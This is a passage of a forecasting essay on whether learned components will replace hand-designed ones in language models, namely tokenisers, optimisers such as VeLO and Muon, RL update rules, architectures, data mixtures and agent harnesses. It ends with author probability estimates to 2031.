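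Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared 85 versions of one network that differed mainly in their tokenisers. Bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on each of four benchmarks. The benchmark scores were noisy, so the true link may be stronger. Careless scoring can even reverse a comparison. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, one BPE model beat a byte model on code when tested fairly, with 0.600 bits per byte, but appeared to lose when tested on passages longer than it had trained on, where it scored 0.843.

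Developers may be able to switch to byte-level models without training new ones from scratch. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a byte-level model converted from an existing model, OLMo 2. The converted model averaged 58.2 on a set of tasks, compared with 58.3 for the original. Conversion makes switching cheaper, but such similar scores give developers little reason to do it.

### Optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. For each weight, training produces a gradient, which shows how a small change would affect the error. AdamW, the standard optimiser according to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), keeps two running averages, m of the gradient and v of its square, and moves each weight by roughly

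step = −learning rate × m / √v

If one weight's gradient is always 0.001 and another's is always 10, the ratio m / √v is 1 for both, so both weights move equally far. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

VeLO replaces this formula with a trained network. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained it on a wide range of small learning problems and tested it on others. They report that it reached the same error as Adam with a tuned learning rate in at most a quarter as many training steps on half of the test tasks, and in less than a sixteenth as many on 14% of them.

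*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It* (2023) reports that training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months. If VeLO made every run four times faster, and each step took no more compute than Adam's, users would save that much compute after replacing about 5,300 TPU-months of ordinary training. The compute used to train VeLO is therefore a smaller obstacle than having to specify the number of steps in a run in advance.

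Hand-designed optimisers have also improved. Muon, a newer one, adjusts a whole table of weights together, whereas AdamW treats each weight separately. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that Muon trains large language models with about half of AdamW's compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers have adopted it. A learned optimiser now has to beat Muon, but VeLO's published results compare it with older rules.

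Developers show little sign of moving towards learned optimisers. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) checked which optimisers were used to train the 28 highest-rated language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Every optimiser that developers had disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

### Reinforcement-learning update rules

In reinforcement learning, an update rule turns an agent's experience into changes to its behaviour. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* describes PPO, a hand-designed rule, as the standard choice, but says researchers often use more specialised rules to get better results. Moving to a new kind of task, such as from video games to robots, takes a lot of expert tuning.

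Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, learned a whole update rule from toy problems, and it then trained agents to play Atari games reasonably well. Five years later a larger project, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, went much further. It worked like this:

1. Many agents play different games, and one shared network calculates how each should change after its latest experience. At first the network's advice is random.
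2. The researchers measure how well the agents do after following it.
3. They adjust the shared network in the direction that would have made the agents better.
4. When the process ends, they freeze the network and use it to train new agents on new games.

The agents also make predictions that nobody has assigned a meaning. The network learned to use some of these to anticipate large rewards. In the reported experiments, a rule learned on 57 Atari games matched or beat the best existing rules on several benchmarks, including games it was not trained on, and rules improved with more, and more varied, training games.

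This is the best evidence so far that learned methods improve faster than hand-designed ones. But it comes from games, which give an exact score after every attempt. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models, where judging an answer can be slow or subjective. Success in games doesn't show that a learned rule would beat the methods they currently use for language models.

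### Network designs and data mixtures

People choose the type, number and order of a network's layers, usually by adapting a design that already works. Wang and colleagues, for example, copied the Qwen3.5 models' ratio of three layers of one kind to one of another. An automated search can instead train many candidate designs and keep the best. This takes a lot of compute, because the best design at small scale may not be the best at large scale, and testing a design at large scale takes a full training run.

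Training can also make part of a design unnecessary. H-Net has a built-in stage that works on chunks. Wang and colleagues' ordinary byte model has no such stage, but its performance hardly changed when they made seven of its 28 layers work on averages of about four bytes each, without retraining. The same change badly damaged a model trained on tokens. The byte model had evidently learned to group local information by itself.

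A data mixture is the share of training text that comes from each source, such as web pages, computer code and mathematics. Developers can set the shares by judgement, or train small models on different mixtures and fit a formula that predicts the best one. The second approach is a hybrid, because people still choose the source categories. It is easy to adopt because the result is a short list of percentages. Its weakness is that it scores mixtures by prediction error, and the mixture with the lowest error may not produce the most useful model.

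### The software around an agent

A language model that acts over many steps needs a harness, software that decides what it sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. Harnesses can change results enormously. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out, scored by how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these scores for the same model in two harnesses:

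| Reasoning setting | Neutral harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the neutral harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. Its best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 in the neutral harness.

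The table shows that how memory was handled made more difference than the amount of reasoning. People wrote the software in both cases, so the result isn't evidence that a learned harness beats a hand-designed one. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's memory system is better in general, because OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the neutral harness took away something they had learned to rely on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two settings raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. To separate the quality of a harness from the effect of training with it, a developer would have to train a model with each harness and test both models in both.

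The result is also weaker evidence of progress than many readers thought. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was measured with the neutral harness. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Other results suggest more strongly that models can take over this work. In the neutral harness, Astra invented a compact notation for recording the state of a game. In a third harness that let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers, planners and programs to check its predictions. ARC Prize doesn't report how much these tools improved the score. The programs are also ordinary code, so like the model-written SAT solvers, they are neither hand-engineered nor learned in the strict sense. But the model wrote them using skills it learned in training, where earlier systems relied on a programmer's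 skills.

### Estimates for each part

In past cases, the expected wait from the first attempt at a learned method to its taking the lead was between 22 and 52 years, depending on how many unfinished cases one includes. If the yearly chance is constant, this implies a 9–20% chance of a crossover in any five years, which is a rough starting point for forecasts. The probabilities in the table are the author's estimates, made in late 2026. "Top ten" means the ten highest-rated models with public weights on the Artificial Analysis index at the deadline. A model counts only if its developer has published the relevant detail.

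| Part | What would count as a replacement | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | At least five of the top ten read text without a fixed vocabulary of multi-byte tokens | End of 2031 | 30% |
| Optimiser | A trained network calculates most weight updates for at least three of the top ten | End of 2031 | 5% |
| Reinforcement-learning rule | A trained network supplies the main update rule for at least one of the top ten | End of 2031 | 15% |
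| Network design | An automated search chose the types and order of layers in at least five of the top ten | End of 2031 | 15% |
| Data mixture | An automated procedure set most of the shares for at least five of the top ten | End of 2031 | 40% |
| Agent harness | On a benchmark released after 2026, a leading model scores within two points as well in a neutral harness as in its developer's own, with both scores below 95% | End of 2029 | 55% |

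The forecast for tokenisers is above the starting rate because learned chunks have won a matched comparison and conversion is possible. It is no higher than 30% because nobody has published such a comparison at the scale of the leading models. Optimisers rate poorly on the last question because no hybrid leads and hand-designed rules are still improving quickly. The update rule has a promising curve, but its performance outside games is unproven. Automated mixtures need the least change to existing systems.

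The harness estimate is high mainly because the model can already do some of the harness's job. The forecast could still be wrong if developers keep training models to depend on the developers' own memory systems, which would preserve the gap however capable the models became.

### Could AI researchers shorten the wait?

AI systems can now do some of the work of replacing a hand-designed part. Green and colleagues' agents wrote specialised SAT solvers quickly and cheaply, and Astra wrote small software libraries for unfamiliar games. Oh and colleagues automated the search for an update rule. Cheap attempts let researchers try more ideas, which is partly how they found the better training methods that helped revive neural networks.

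But writing code takes up only part of the wait. Limisiewicz and colleagues had to train more than a thousand models to compare token lengths, and VeLO needed thousands of TPU-months of training after its developers had designed it. Suppose, for illustration, that people's thinking and programming take up a third of a 22-year wait, and training runs, data and better hardware take up the rest. Making the first third ten times faster would cut the wait to about 15 years, and no further speedup of that third could bring it below 14.7 years unless the agents also reduced the compute that the experiments need.

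The evidence on originality is not encouraging so far, since Green and colleagues' agents relied on published techniques. AI systems that do research can also improve hand-designed methods. Language models have already improved hand-written SAT solvers, and they might find a better formula than Muon, a hand-designed optimizer, just as easily as a better version of VeLO, a learned one. A better formula would speed up progress but delay the point at which learned methods overtake hand-designed ones.

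If AI researchers doubled the pace of everything, including experiments, the starting five-year chance would rise from 9–20% to about 17–37%. The estimates in the table assume a smaller acceleration. If agents produced a new training method that other laboratories adopted, that would justify raising the estimates, and it would be much stronger evidence than machines writing a growing share of code.
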